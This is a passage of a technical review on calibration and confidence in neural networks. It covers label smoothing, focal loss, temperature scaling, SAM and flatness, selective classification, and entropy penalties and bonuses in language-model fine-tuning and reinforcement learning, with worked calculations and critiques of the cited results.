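Focal loss halved the ECE, but after temperature scaling its advantage over cross-entropy was 0.05 percentage points, well within the variation between seeds. Two refinements of focal loss ended at an ECE of 0.97% and 1.00%. So on this dataset, focal loss improved calibration almost entirely by changing the overall level of confidence, which temperature scaling can also do by fitting one number after training.

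Mixup, which also softens the labels, did slightly worse than cross-entropy after scaling. The direction fits Wang, Feng and Zhang's argument, but the difference is again within the variation between seeds. The comparison doesn't include label smoothing itself.

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data does not keep a network calibrated when the inputs change, for example because of a noisy camera. A training method could therefore be useful even if it brings no gain on clean test images.

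### What smoothing removes from the logits

ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. The other probabilities can also be informative. For example, a network that gives a photo of a toy poodle a much higher probability of being a miniature poodle than a tench, which is a fish, has learned something about which classes are similar.

Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing erases much of this information. They plotted the features that enter the last layer for three classes at a time. With hard labels, each class formed a broad cluster, and the images within it differed in how close they lay to the other classes. With smoothing, the training images formed tight clusters that were about equally far apart, because the smoothed target gives every wrong class the same probability.

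The loss shows up in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher's probabilities. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student reached only 0.91%.

They also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which of 600 training images the network was given. The maximum is ln 600, or about 6.4. Late in training the estimate fell, especially with smoothing, to slightly above ln 2, or about 0.7. At ln 2, the difference would reveal only which of the two classes the image belongs to.

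### Answering only when confident

In selective classification, a network declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate on those answers. Confidence matters here only for ranking predictions, so ECE can improve while selective classification gets worse.

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports that label smoothing makes a classifier's confidence less useful for deciding which predictions to reject. Zhu and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2022, for convolutional networks and a single value of ε, the smoothing strength. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet and a network that labels every pixel of street scenes, and changed only ε between runs. They left out mixup and similar methods because those also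 alter the labels.

Label smoothing made the networks slightly more accurate when they answered every input. As they answered a smaller share of inputs, they became less accurate than networks trained on hard labels, and more smoothing made them worse still. When Xia and colleagues allowed an error rate of only 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could answer almost no inputs. In one street scene, both kinds of network mistook part of a pavement for road, but the smoothed one was far more confident in the mistake.

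Unfamiliar images made the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted each network's predictions only for the 9,088 images, a tenth of the total, on which its confidence was highest.

| Network | ε | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
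| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0 | 90 | 35 | 1.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.1 | 158 | 102 | 2.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.3 | 254 | 294 | 6.0% |

With label smoothing at the usual ε = 0.1, the number of errors nearly tripled for the ResNet-50 and doubled for the ViT-S/16, a vision transformer. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100, where smoothing brought no gain in accuracy to offset it. It was weaker on two small tables of customer data, possibly because those tasks are easier to fit.

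Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention using it. Xia and colleagues suggest its use could explain why several highly accurate public models have confidence scores that are surprisingly unreliable for deciding when to abstain.

### Why the ranking gets worse

Label smoothing can damage the ranking of predictions by confidence, and Xia and colleagues trace this damage to predictions that the network has not fitted well. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would have lower confidence everywhere but rank its predictions in the same order, because smoothing mixes the same uniform distribution into every label.

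Smoothing always pushes the labelled logit down and the others slightly up, so it lowers the top logit if the prediction is right and slightly raises it if the prediction is wrong. On average, the push down on the top logit is

ε · (probability that the prediction is right) − ε/K

Suppose a ten-class network has a confidence of 0.9 in its answers on two images, but the first answer has a 95% chance of being right and the second has a 60% chance. With ε = 0.1, label smoothing's downward push is 0.085 on the first image and 0.050 on the second. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence more for the more reliable answer, which works against using confidence to rank answers by reliability.

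The same calculation shows how the output regularisers differ. The table gives the downward push on the top logit that each one adds to plain cross-entropy when a ten-class network assigns its top class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the others.

| Loss | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.090 | −0.010 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.097 | 0.069 |
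| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| MaxSup, α = 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The confidence penalty depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it penalizes a prediction equally whether it is right or wrong. The same is true of MaxSup, Zhou and colleagues' proposed replacement for label smoothing. If the explanation is correct, neither should damage the ranking as label smoothing does, and focal loss should do so only mildly. Xia and colleagues' experiments compare label smoothing with cross-entropy, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

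These gradients act during training, but selective classification concerns new images, so Xia and colleagues measured the top logit on held-out images. Among predictions of equal confidence, the smoothed network's wrong answers had higher top logits than its right ones. The network trained with hard labels showed hardly any difference.

### Repairing the ranking afterwards

If wrong answers have unusually high top logits for their confidence, a score that accounts for the size of the logits can pick them out. Cattelan and Silva had already proposed such a score, called logit normalisation. It subtracts the mean from the logits, divides them by their p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values to the power p), and ranks predictions by the highest result instead of by confidence. They choose p by searching on validation data.

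Two ten-class predictions can have the same confidence, 0.90, but different normalised scores. In the first, the nine wrong classes are equally unlikely, and the top logit is 4.0 after subtracting the mean. In the second, one wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability and the other eight logits are far lower, so the top logit is 8.2 after the same subtraction. With p = 4, the normalised scores are 1.00 and 0.94, so normalisation ranks the second prediction lower.

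Logit normalisation restored most of the lost performance in Xia and colleagues' smoothed networks and made little difference to those trained on hard labels. It doesn't change the predicted classes, so a user can keep the accuracy gained from smoothing. The size of the logits still contained information about which answers to trust, but the usual confidence score can't use it. Normalisation helps only if the user has access to the logits and knows that the score needs changing.

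### Training methods that seek flat minima

SAM improved calibration more consistently than focal loss did. Tan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for ordinary training and used the same values for SAM, so the tuning did not favour SAM. They also trained three networks on ImageNet and tested them on clean images and on images with impulse noise (random black and white specks).

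| Network | Optimiser | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE with impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 76.97% | 3.39% | 1.80% | 17.29% |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.32% | 1.52% | 1.54% | 6.92% |
| ViT-S/32 | AdamW | 65.03% | 9.11% | 2.63% | 19.57% |
| ViT-S/32 | SAM | 69.21% | 3.04% | 1.18% | 7.89% |
| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 71.35% | 9.72% | 3.66% | 18.63% |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.42% | 1.76% | 1.66% | 5.02% |

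Unlike focal loss on CIFAR-10, SAM kept a calibration advantage after temperature scaling, although it was small for the ResNet-50. The networks trained with SAM also stayed much better calibrated on noisy images. Higher accuracy explains some of these gains, because a network that makes fewer mistakes has less overconfidence to correct, but it can't explain most of them. For the ViT-S/16, the error rate fell by about a seventh, while the ECE fell by more than four fifths.

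Tan and colleagues explain the effect as a hidden entropy bonus. SAM computes the loss after moving the weights a distance ρ uphill. Provided the loss doesn't curve downwards too strongly along the way, it rises by at least ρ/2 times the length of the gradient. The probability of the labelled class therefore falls from p to some p̃ of at most

p · exp(−ρ‖∇ℓ‖/2)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss. From this they derive a lower bound on the loss that SAM minimises:

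shifted loss ≥ original loss − λH(p) + H(p̃), with λ = (1 − p̃)/(1 − p)

Here H is the entropy of a two-way choice between the labelled class and all the others. Because λ is greater than 1, they interpret the bound as rewarding entropy at the original weights.

With p = 0.95 and ρ‖∇ℓ‖ = 0.2, p̃ is at most 0.86. At p̃ = 0.86, λ is 2.8, the shifted loss is 0.15 and the bound is −0.10. This bound is too loose for us to infer much about what minimising the loss will do. The lower probability also increases the magnitude of the gradient with respect to the labelled logit from 0.05 to 0.14, which by itself would raise confidence. The measurements show that SAM restrains confidence in practice, but this argument doesn't establish why.

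CSAM, a modified version of SAM, gives less weight to examples that still have a probability above one half after the shift. It therefore combines a method based on output probabilities with one based on the network's weights, and it lowered ECE further on all three ImageNet networks, to 1.18% for the ResNet-50.

### Does curvature explain focal loss?

In *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, Kimura and Naganuma (2024) claim that focal loss calibrates networks by reducing curvature. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-100 with increasing values of γ. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the validation loss fell steadily for every architecture, but ECE fell at first and then rose again. ECE was lowest with γ around 3 or 4 for most architectures and around 10 for a vision transformer.

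The flattest networks were not the best calibrated, which suggests that flatness does not produce calibration. Confidence alone explains the U-shape more easily, since raising γ would first remove overconfidence and then produce underconfidence.

The fall in curvature is also hard to interpret because Kimura and Naganuma don't specify whether they computed the validation Hessian with cross-entropy or focal loss. Their derivation compares the two losses at the same weights, where focal loss is flatter because it counts well-classified examples less. For two classes and p = 0.9, the curvature in the logit gap is 0.09 for cross-entropy and 0.0077 for focal loss with γ = 2. If they used focal loss for the Hessian, much of the measured flattening would have appeared even if training had found the same minimum.

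Their second experiment penalized curvature directly by adding a multiple of the Hessian's trace to the cross-entropy loss of a small network with 100 hidden units, trained on CIFAR-10. Stronger penalties gave a lower trace and a lower ECE. However, they report no accuracies for these runs, and a strong penalty could also have lowered confidence by keeping the network from fitting its training data.

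### Flat prompts for vision-language models

The most recent case for flatness comes from work on models such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with texts like "a photo of a dog". For each test image, test-time prompt tuning (TPT) takes one gradient step on the prompt's numerical representation to lower the entropy of the prediction. This is the opposite of a confidence penalty and, as expected, it makes calibration worse. Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.6%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 4.7% to 11.7%.

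An existing remedy, O-TPT, adds a term that pushes the text features of different classes apart. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* that such terms work because they make the gradient step resemble a step of SAM. Their method, flatness-aware prompt pretraining (FPP), changes only the starting prompt. Before any test image arrives, it searches for a prompt whose text features stay close to the original ones and barely move under small random changes.

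The table compares these methods with SAM and with ASAM, a version of SAM that adjusts for the scale of the weights. Sharpness here means the largest rise in the entropy loss within a small distance of the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 64.62% | 11.67% | 1.23 |
| O-TPT's extra term first, then a TPT step | 64.29% | 11.78% | 1.22 |
| O-TPT | 64.12% | 4.46% | 1.16 |
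| TPT with ASAM | 64.18% | 9.78% | 1.12 |
| TPT with SAM | 61.59% | 4.15% | 0.78 |
| FPP | 65.37% | 4.13% | 0.52 |

In the second row, applying O-TPT's extra term in a separate step lowered neither sharpness nor ECE. Jang and colleagues conclude that flatness matters and the term itself does not. But ASAM produced flatter prompts than O-TPT and had more than twice its ECE, and FPP produced much flatter prompts than SAM and had practically the same ECE. Something other than this measure of sharpness must account for a large part of the differences in ECE.

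They also sorted test images by the sharpness of their tuned prompts and found the lowest ECE in the flattest third. Easy images could produce this pattern even if flatness has no effect on calibration. A small change to the prompt barely affects the entropy of a very confident prediction, so sharpness is low, and if the image is easy the prediction is usually right, so ECE is low too. Sharpness also depends on confidence at the other extreme, because a uniform prediction already has the highest possible entropy and therefore a sharpness of zero.

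FPP's lead over O-TPT in average ECE comes from a single dataset, EuroSAT, which contains satellite images. FPP cut ECE there from 13.0% to 5.2% and raised accuracy by almost 8 points. Without EuroSAT, O-TPT has the lower average, 3.5% against 4.0%. O-TPT also has the lower ECE on six of the ten datasets.

An ablation also casts doubt on how much of FPP's improvement comes from flatness. When Jang and colleagues pretrained the prompt only to keep its text features close to the original ones, with no flatness term, ECE still fell from 11.7% to 7.1%, about three fifths of FPP's total improvement. Adding the flatness term lowered it to 4.1%, so the term did help, but they don't report how flat the prompts were without it.

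### Do flatness and output penalties work by the same route?

Temperature scaling shows that better calibration does not require a flatter minimum. Suppose a ten-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.9999 on its training images, and we divide its last layer's weights by 1.9, the temperature that Müller and colleagues fitted on CIFAR-100. The probability drops to 0.978, and the largest eigenvalue of the logit curvature rises from 0.00011 to 0.024. The logits also become less sensitive to the earlier weights, but this reduces sharpness by a factor of only 3.6. The network would be at least 60 times as sharp, and would still predict the same classes and probably be much better calibrated.

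Trained networks can show the same combination. When Mason-Williams and colleagues compared regularisers on CIFAR, SAM combined with data augmentation lowered one measure of sharpness but not others.

Output penalties therefore seem to improve ECE mainly by lowering overall confidence, which does not require flatness. SAM also lowers confidence, but it keeps an advantage after temperature scaling, which suggests that it changes which predictions get high confidence as well. It is still unknown whether flatness causes this second effect.

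Xia and colleagues trained a vision transformer with SAM so that it would reach reasonable accuracy without heavy data augmentation. Adding label smoothing with ε = 0.1 doubled the number of errors among its most confident predictions. If label smoothing and SAM worked in the same way, combining them should at least not have worsened the ranking of predictions by confidence.

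## Do the same effects appear in language models and reinforcement learning?

Label smoothing usually improves the calibration of fine-tuned language models, with little effect on their accuracy. Some recent experiments with entropy terms improved accuracy by raising output entropy, and others by lowering it. In reinforcement learning, more random behaviour can smooth the objective, but a smoother objective is not the same as a wide minimum.

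### Penalties over 100,000 tokens

A language model's vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments). With ε = 0.1 and 100,000 tokens, label smoothing gives the token in the training text a target probability of 0.900001 and every other token 0.000001. If 20 tokens would have been acceptable, the 19 that the text didn't use get a total of 0.000019. Almost all of the remaining 0.1 goes to tokens that make no sense in that position.

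Suppose a model matches these targets exactly and generates text by sampling from its probabilities. Each token then has a 10% chance of coming from the tail, so only 12% of 20-token samples contain no tail tokens. Sampling at a lower temperature mostly removes this problem. At a temperature of 0.6, the tail's share falls to about 0.001%.

The size of the vocabulary hardly affects the logit curvature at the smoothed optimum. The largest eigenvalue is 0.090 for a language model's vocabulary, compared with 0.091 for ten classes.

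The confidence penalty depends much more on vocabulary size. At β = 0.1, its best output gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9996 with ten classes, but only 0.78 with 100,000 tokens.

| β | Labelled token | All other tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| 0.06 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The change is abrupt because a small probability spread over a large vocabulary of K tokens adds a lot of entropy. Moving a small share m of the probability to the tail raises cross-entropy by about m and entropy by at least m · ln K. The penalty therefore starts to favour a substantial tail when β · ln K approaches 1, which happens at a β of about 0.087 for 100,000 tokens.

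### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which trains a language model on requests paired with good answers, tends to make the model overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

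Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested label smoothing as a remedy. They tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, with hard labels and, separately, with a smoothing strength of 0.1. They then tested the tuned models on three multiple-choice tests. The table shows the results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

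| Tuning data | Model | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, smoothing | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 34.3% | 12.5% |
| Tulu3 | Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Tulu3 | LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
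| Tulu3 | Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 35.3% | 1.6% |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons across the three tests, and accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B have identical accuracy and calibration figures after tuning on Alpaca, both with and without smoothing, which looks like a copying error.

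Within the LLaMA3 family, label smoothing clearly helped the model with 8 billion weights but had much less effect on those with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues explain this by a limit on how confident a small model can be, which leaves less overconfidence for smoothing to correct. The last layer computes each logit from D features, where D is the hidden size, so bounds on the features and weights limit the length of the logit vector to a multiple of √D. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 10, no token can get a probability above 0.18. At a maximum length of 20, the limit is 0.9998.

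Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this explanation well. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it had the worst calibration of the three models on MMLU and improved the most. Huang and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, which keeps the model's logits within fixed limits. But shrinking the logits raises the minimum entropy, so by their theorem soft-capping should make overconfidence harder.

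The experiments do not measure flatness. Their tables also include no temperature-scaled baseline, which matters because temperature scaling matched or beat label smoothing in image classifiers. Multiple-choice tests can't show whether longer written answers are well calibrated.

Label smoothing used to take a lot of memory with a large vocabulary. Efficient implementations of cross-entropy save memory by storing only the labelled logit, but smoothing needs the sum of all the logits. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma2's vocabulary, a standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues cut this to 1,164 megabytes by adding up the logits in small blocks.

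### Raising or lowering entropy in fine-tuning

Developers often train reasoning models first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. The initial fine-tuning can put so much probability on one next token that the model has few alternatives left to explore. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with an entropy term, another name for the confidence penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by another model.

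Small penalty strengths barely raised entropy, while strengths of 0.08 and above could push some predictions close to uniform. This agrees well with the threshold of about 0.087 calculated above, which depends only on the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Pereyra and colleagues could use β = 2.0 on the Penn Treebank, perhaps because their network was much less certain to begin with.

The term did not help even at a workable strength. The table shows the average scores on mathematics and three tests of other knowledge.

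| Fine-tuning method | Entropy | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 48.5 | 51.3 |
| With entropy term | 0.36 | 48.1 | 50.4 |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 51.5 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 53.7 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 54.2 |

PSFT limits how far each update can move the model, and GEM is another method for preserving diversity. Wang and colleagues propose CurioSFT. GEM had twice the entropy of PSFT but a lower mathematics score, so entropy alone does not explain the ranking.

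Wang and colleagues argue that a uniform penalty doesn't account for differences between tokens. A number or a name in a solution often has only one right value, while a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marks a point where the reasoning could branch. When they applied the entropy term only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, the score on other knowledge rose to 52.3, a point above ordinary fine-tuning.

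CurioSFT trains the model to match a copy of itself at a higher temperature. The temperature rises most where the copy is already uncertain, and the tokens' ranking by probability stays the same. Models fine-tuned this way gained an average of 5.0 points in the later reinforcement learning stage.

In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) add the entropy term with the opposite sign, so that it penalizes uncertain predictions. They consider problems that have many correct solutions but only one in the training data. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives that solution, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to other correct solutions or to wrong ones.

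Their example has three answers, of which the first two are correct. Model A gives the three answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so it is always right. Model B can memorise which correct answer appeared with each training question. It gives that answer a probability of 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4. Cross-entropy is 0.69 for A and 0.47 for B, so minimising it favours B, even though B is wrong a quarter of the time.

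The entropy is 0.69 for A and 0.90 for B, so penalizing entropy narrows the difference in loss. With a penalty weight above about 1.08, A has the lower total loss. This result depends on the example, since a model could also have low entropy because it puts most of its probability on a wrong answer.

In experiments, penalising high entropy raised accuracy on all three benchmarks. With the best of the penalty strengths tried, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 58.2% on GSM8K (school mathematics), from 52.7% to 57.1% on MBPP (short Python programs), and from 42.0% to 47.2% on MATH (competition problems). On MBPP, most of the gain disappeared when the penalty was too strong. The gains also largely disappeared when the training data contained only final answers, as expected if the benefit comes from having several possible solutions.

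These results show that accuracy can improve without higher output entropy. They don't directly contradict CurioSFT, because Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured whether a single answer was right, while Wang and colleagues also wanted to preserve alternatives for later training. By the earlier derivation, lowering the entropy of predictions that are already fairly confident should reduce the logit curvature, but neither study measured sharpness.

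### What an entropy bonus does in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of labels. Its policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and training raises the expected total reward. An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient τ, to the reward at each step. The bonus was originally meant to keep the program exploring, because it can't learn that an action is good without trying it.

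Suppose there are two actions with rewards of 1 and 2, and the policy chooses the better one with probability p. Let g be the amount by which the better action's logit exceeds the other's. The slope of the objective in g is

p(1 − p)(1 − τg)

Without a bonus, τ is zero and the slope is p(1 − p). If the policy has almost settled on the worse action, with p = 0.001, the slope is only 0.001 and learning nearly stops. With τ = 0.1 the slope is 69% larger, because g is −6.9, but it is still small. The bonus therefore works best if it acts before the policy settles.

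The region around this bad policy is very flat, and this flatness traps the policy. Under the wide-minimum argument in supervised learning, flatness is a sign of a good solution.

### Does entropy smooth the objective?

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) asked whether the entropy bonus also makes the objective easier to optimise. They began with a 5-by-5 grid that had a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They could compute the gradient exactly here, so any difficulty could not come from noisy estimates.

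About 25% of random starting points led to the smaller reward. In those runs, the weights ended in a flat region, separated from the better solution by a valley of poor policies. With an entropy bonus that faded during training, no run ended at the smaller reward. The bonus added a slope where the original objective had been flat, and a more random policy opened a path across the valley.

Ahmed and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots and controlled randomness directly instead of adding a bonus. They fixed the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian distribution from which each policy drew its actions. For the Hopper and Walker robots, the best learning rate was ten times higher with σ = 1 than with σ = 0.1, and more random policies ended with two to eight times the reward. In Hopper, the curvature along a direction of improvement also fluctuated less with larger σ. For the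 third robot, HalfCheetah, randomness had little effect on the curvature or the final reward.

A simple calculation shows how random actions can smooth an objective. Suppose the reward for action a contains a ripple, cos(5a). If the action is Gaussian with mean μ, the average reward is

exp(−25σ²/2) · cos(5μ)

With σ = 0.1 the ripple keeps 88% of its height, and with σ = 1 it almost vanishes. The average reward becomes smoother at every μ, even if the weights don't change.

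Ahmed and colleagues evaluated the same weights in Hopper with different amounts of randomness (σ). With no randomness, about 85% of the directions they sampled curved downwards, as at a local peak. With σ = 1, almost all the measured curvature was within the sampling noise.

The wide-minimum argument concerns which weights training reaches when the loss is fixed, and it predicts better performance on new data, whereas Ahmed and colleagues changed the objective and studied how easily training improved it. They found that final Hopper solutions trained with σ = 0.1 had about three times as many downward-curving directions as those trained with σ = 1, but they did not test whether the flatter solutions transferred to new environments. Better optimisation could also explain CPR's gains on Atari games.

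The relation between entropy and sharpness can reverse depending on the policy's distribution. For Gaussian policies with standard deviation σ, *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives conditions under which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grows as 1/σ² when σ approaches zero. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 would then make the objective about 100 times as sharp. This matches the curvature of a Gaussian's log-density with respect to its mean, which is 1/σ² in magnitude, whereas the curvature of softmax with respect to its logits vanishes as one probability approaches 1. Language models use softmax, so results for robots with Gaussian policies may not apply to them.

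### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train language models to reason, especially on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. During this training, the model's average entropy per token often falls close to zero, which researchers call entropy collapse.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the collapse in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H with

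R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy is 0.27 at an entropy of 0.5 and can't exceed 0.4, its value at zero entropy. Fitted to the first 36 steps of training, the formula predicted the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point.

The fit doesn't prove that entropy limits accuracy, because both change steadily during training. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other training set-ups show different patterns.

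They argue that entropy collapses because the model's likely choices also tend to earn higher rewards. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. Rewarding the likely token might raise its probability to 0.95, which lowers entropy to 0.20. Rewarding the unlikely one might raise its probability to 0.2, which increases entropy to 0.50. In general, the change in entropy is approximately proportional to the negative covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit.

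An ordinary entropy bonus didn't solve the problem. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with the other settings.

Cui and colleagues instead restricted updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov ignores a random 0.02% of the tokens, chosen from those with high covariance, and KL-Cov penalises large changes on the top 0.02% to 0.2%. For a model with 32 billion weights, the mean score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.2 to 50.6 with Clip-Cov and 51.6 with KL-Cov. For one with 7 billion, it rose from 39.1 to 41.7 and 41.1. (These are means of the published scores, which differ slightly from the averages printed in the paper.)

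Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found less benefit in average accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Their adaptive bonus applied only when entropy fell below a threshold, much like the one Pereyra and colleagues suggested for the confidence penalty. The table shows the average accuracy over 64 attempts and the share of problems solved at least once.

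| Method | Entropy | Mathematics, average accuracy | Mathematics, solved at least once | Coding and instructions, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 44.99% | 71.26% | 21.10% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.05% | 72.12% | 19.21% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.35% | 73.75% | 17.98% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 44.96% | 75.83% | 19.45% |
| Entropy-Adv | 0.017 | 45.54% | 70.95% | 20.48% |

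Higher entropy helped the model find a correct answer at least once, but didn't reliably improve its typical answer. Entropy-Adv, which adds an entropy term to each token's advantage, had the highest average mathematics score and the lowest entropy in the table. Scores on coding and instruction following fell slightly with every method that raised entropy.

Ordinary GRPO training made the model overconfident. The model gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed. Jin and colleagues found that a small positive entropy bonus reduced this effect and a negative one made it worse. In image classifiers, by contrast, label smoothing made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

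Later work supports controlling individual tokens over a uniform bonus. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, reports that covariance control worked better than a global bonus, though it did not prevent every collapse. In some runs, low entropy coincided with useful improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that some researchers improved performance by minimising entropy, and raises the question of whether entropy directly affects performance at all.

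### Has anyone measured flatness here?

Neither Cui and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report flatness alongside their entropy results, so their experiments can't test the wide-minimum argument. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) uses "flatness" to describe the policy's entropy, meaning how evenly its probabilities are spread, rather than the width of a minimum.

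Some researchers look for flat regions of the objective without an entropy bonus. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies a method like SAM to GRPO. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) limits large gradients by giving less weight to improbable tokens, which also weakens the rewards for unlikely but successful tokens. According to Cui and colleagues' analysis, rewarding these tokens raises entropy, so a method designed to find flatter regions could work against one designed to preserve exploration.

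Confidence would again make sharpness hard to interpret after entropy collapse, since a model could look flat simply because it has stopped exploring. In the example with two actions, the slope and curvature of the expected reward both approach zero as the policy becomes certain, whether it has chosen the better or worse action.

The nearest direct measurements come from preference tuning, which trains a language model to favour one answer over another. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) estimated the Hessian for models trained with two such methods. Its eigenvalues ranged from −143.1 to 149.6 for DPO and from −106.9 to 158.8 for SimPO. The negative eigenvalues show that the objective still curved strongly downwards in some directions, so these models had not reached a minimum, wide or narrow.
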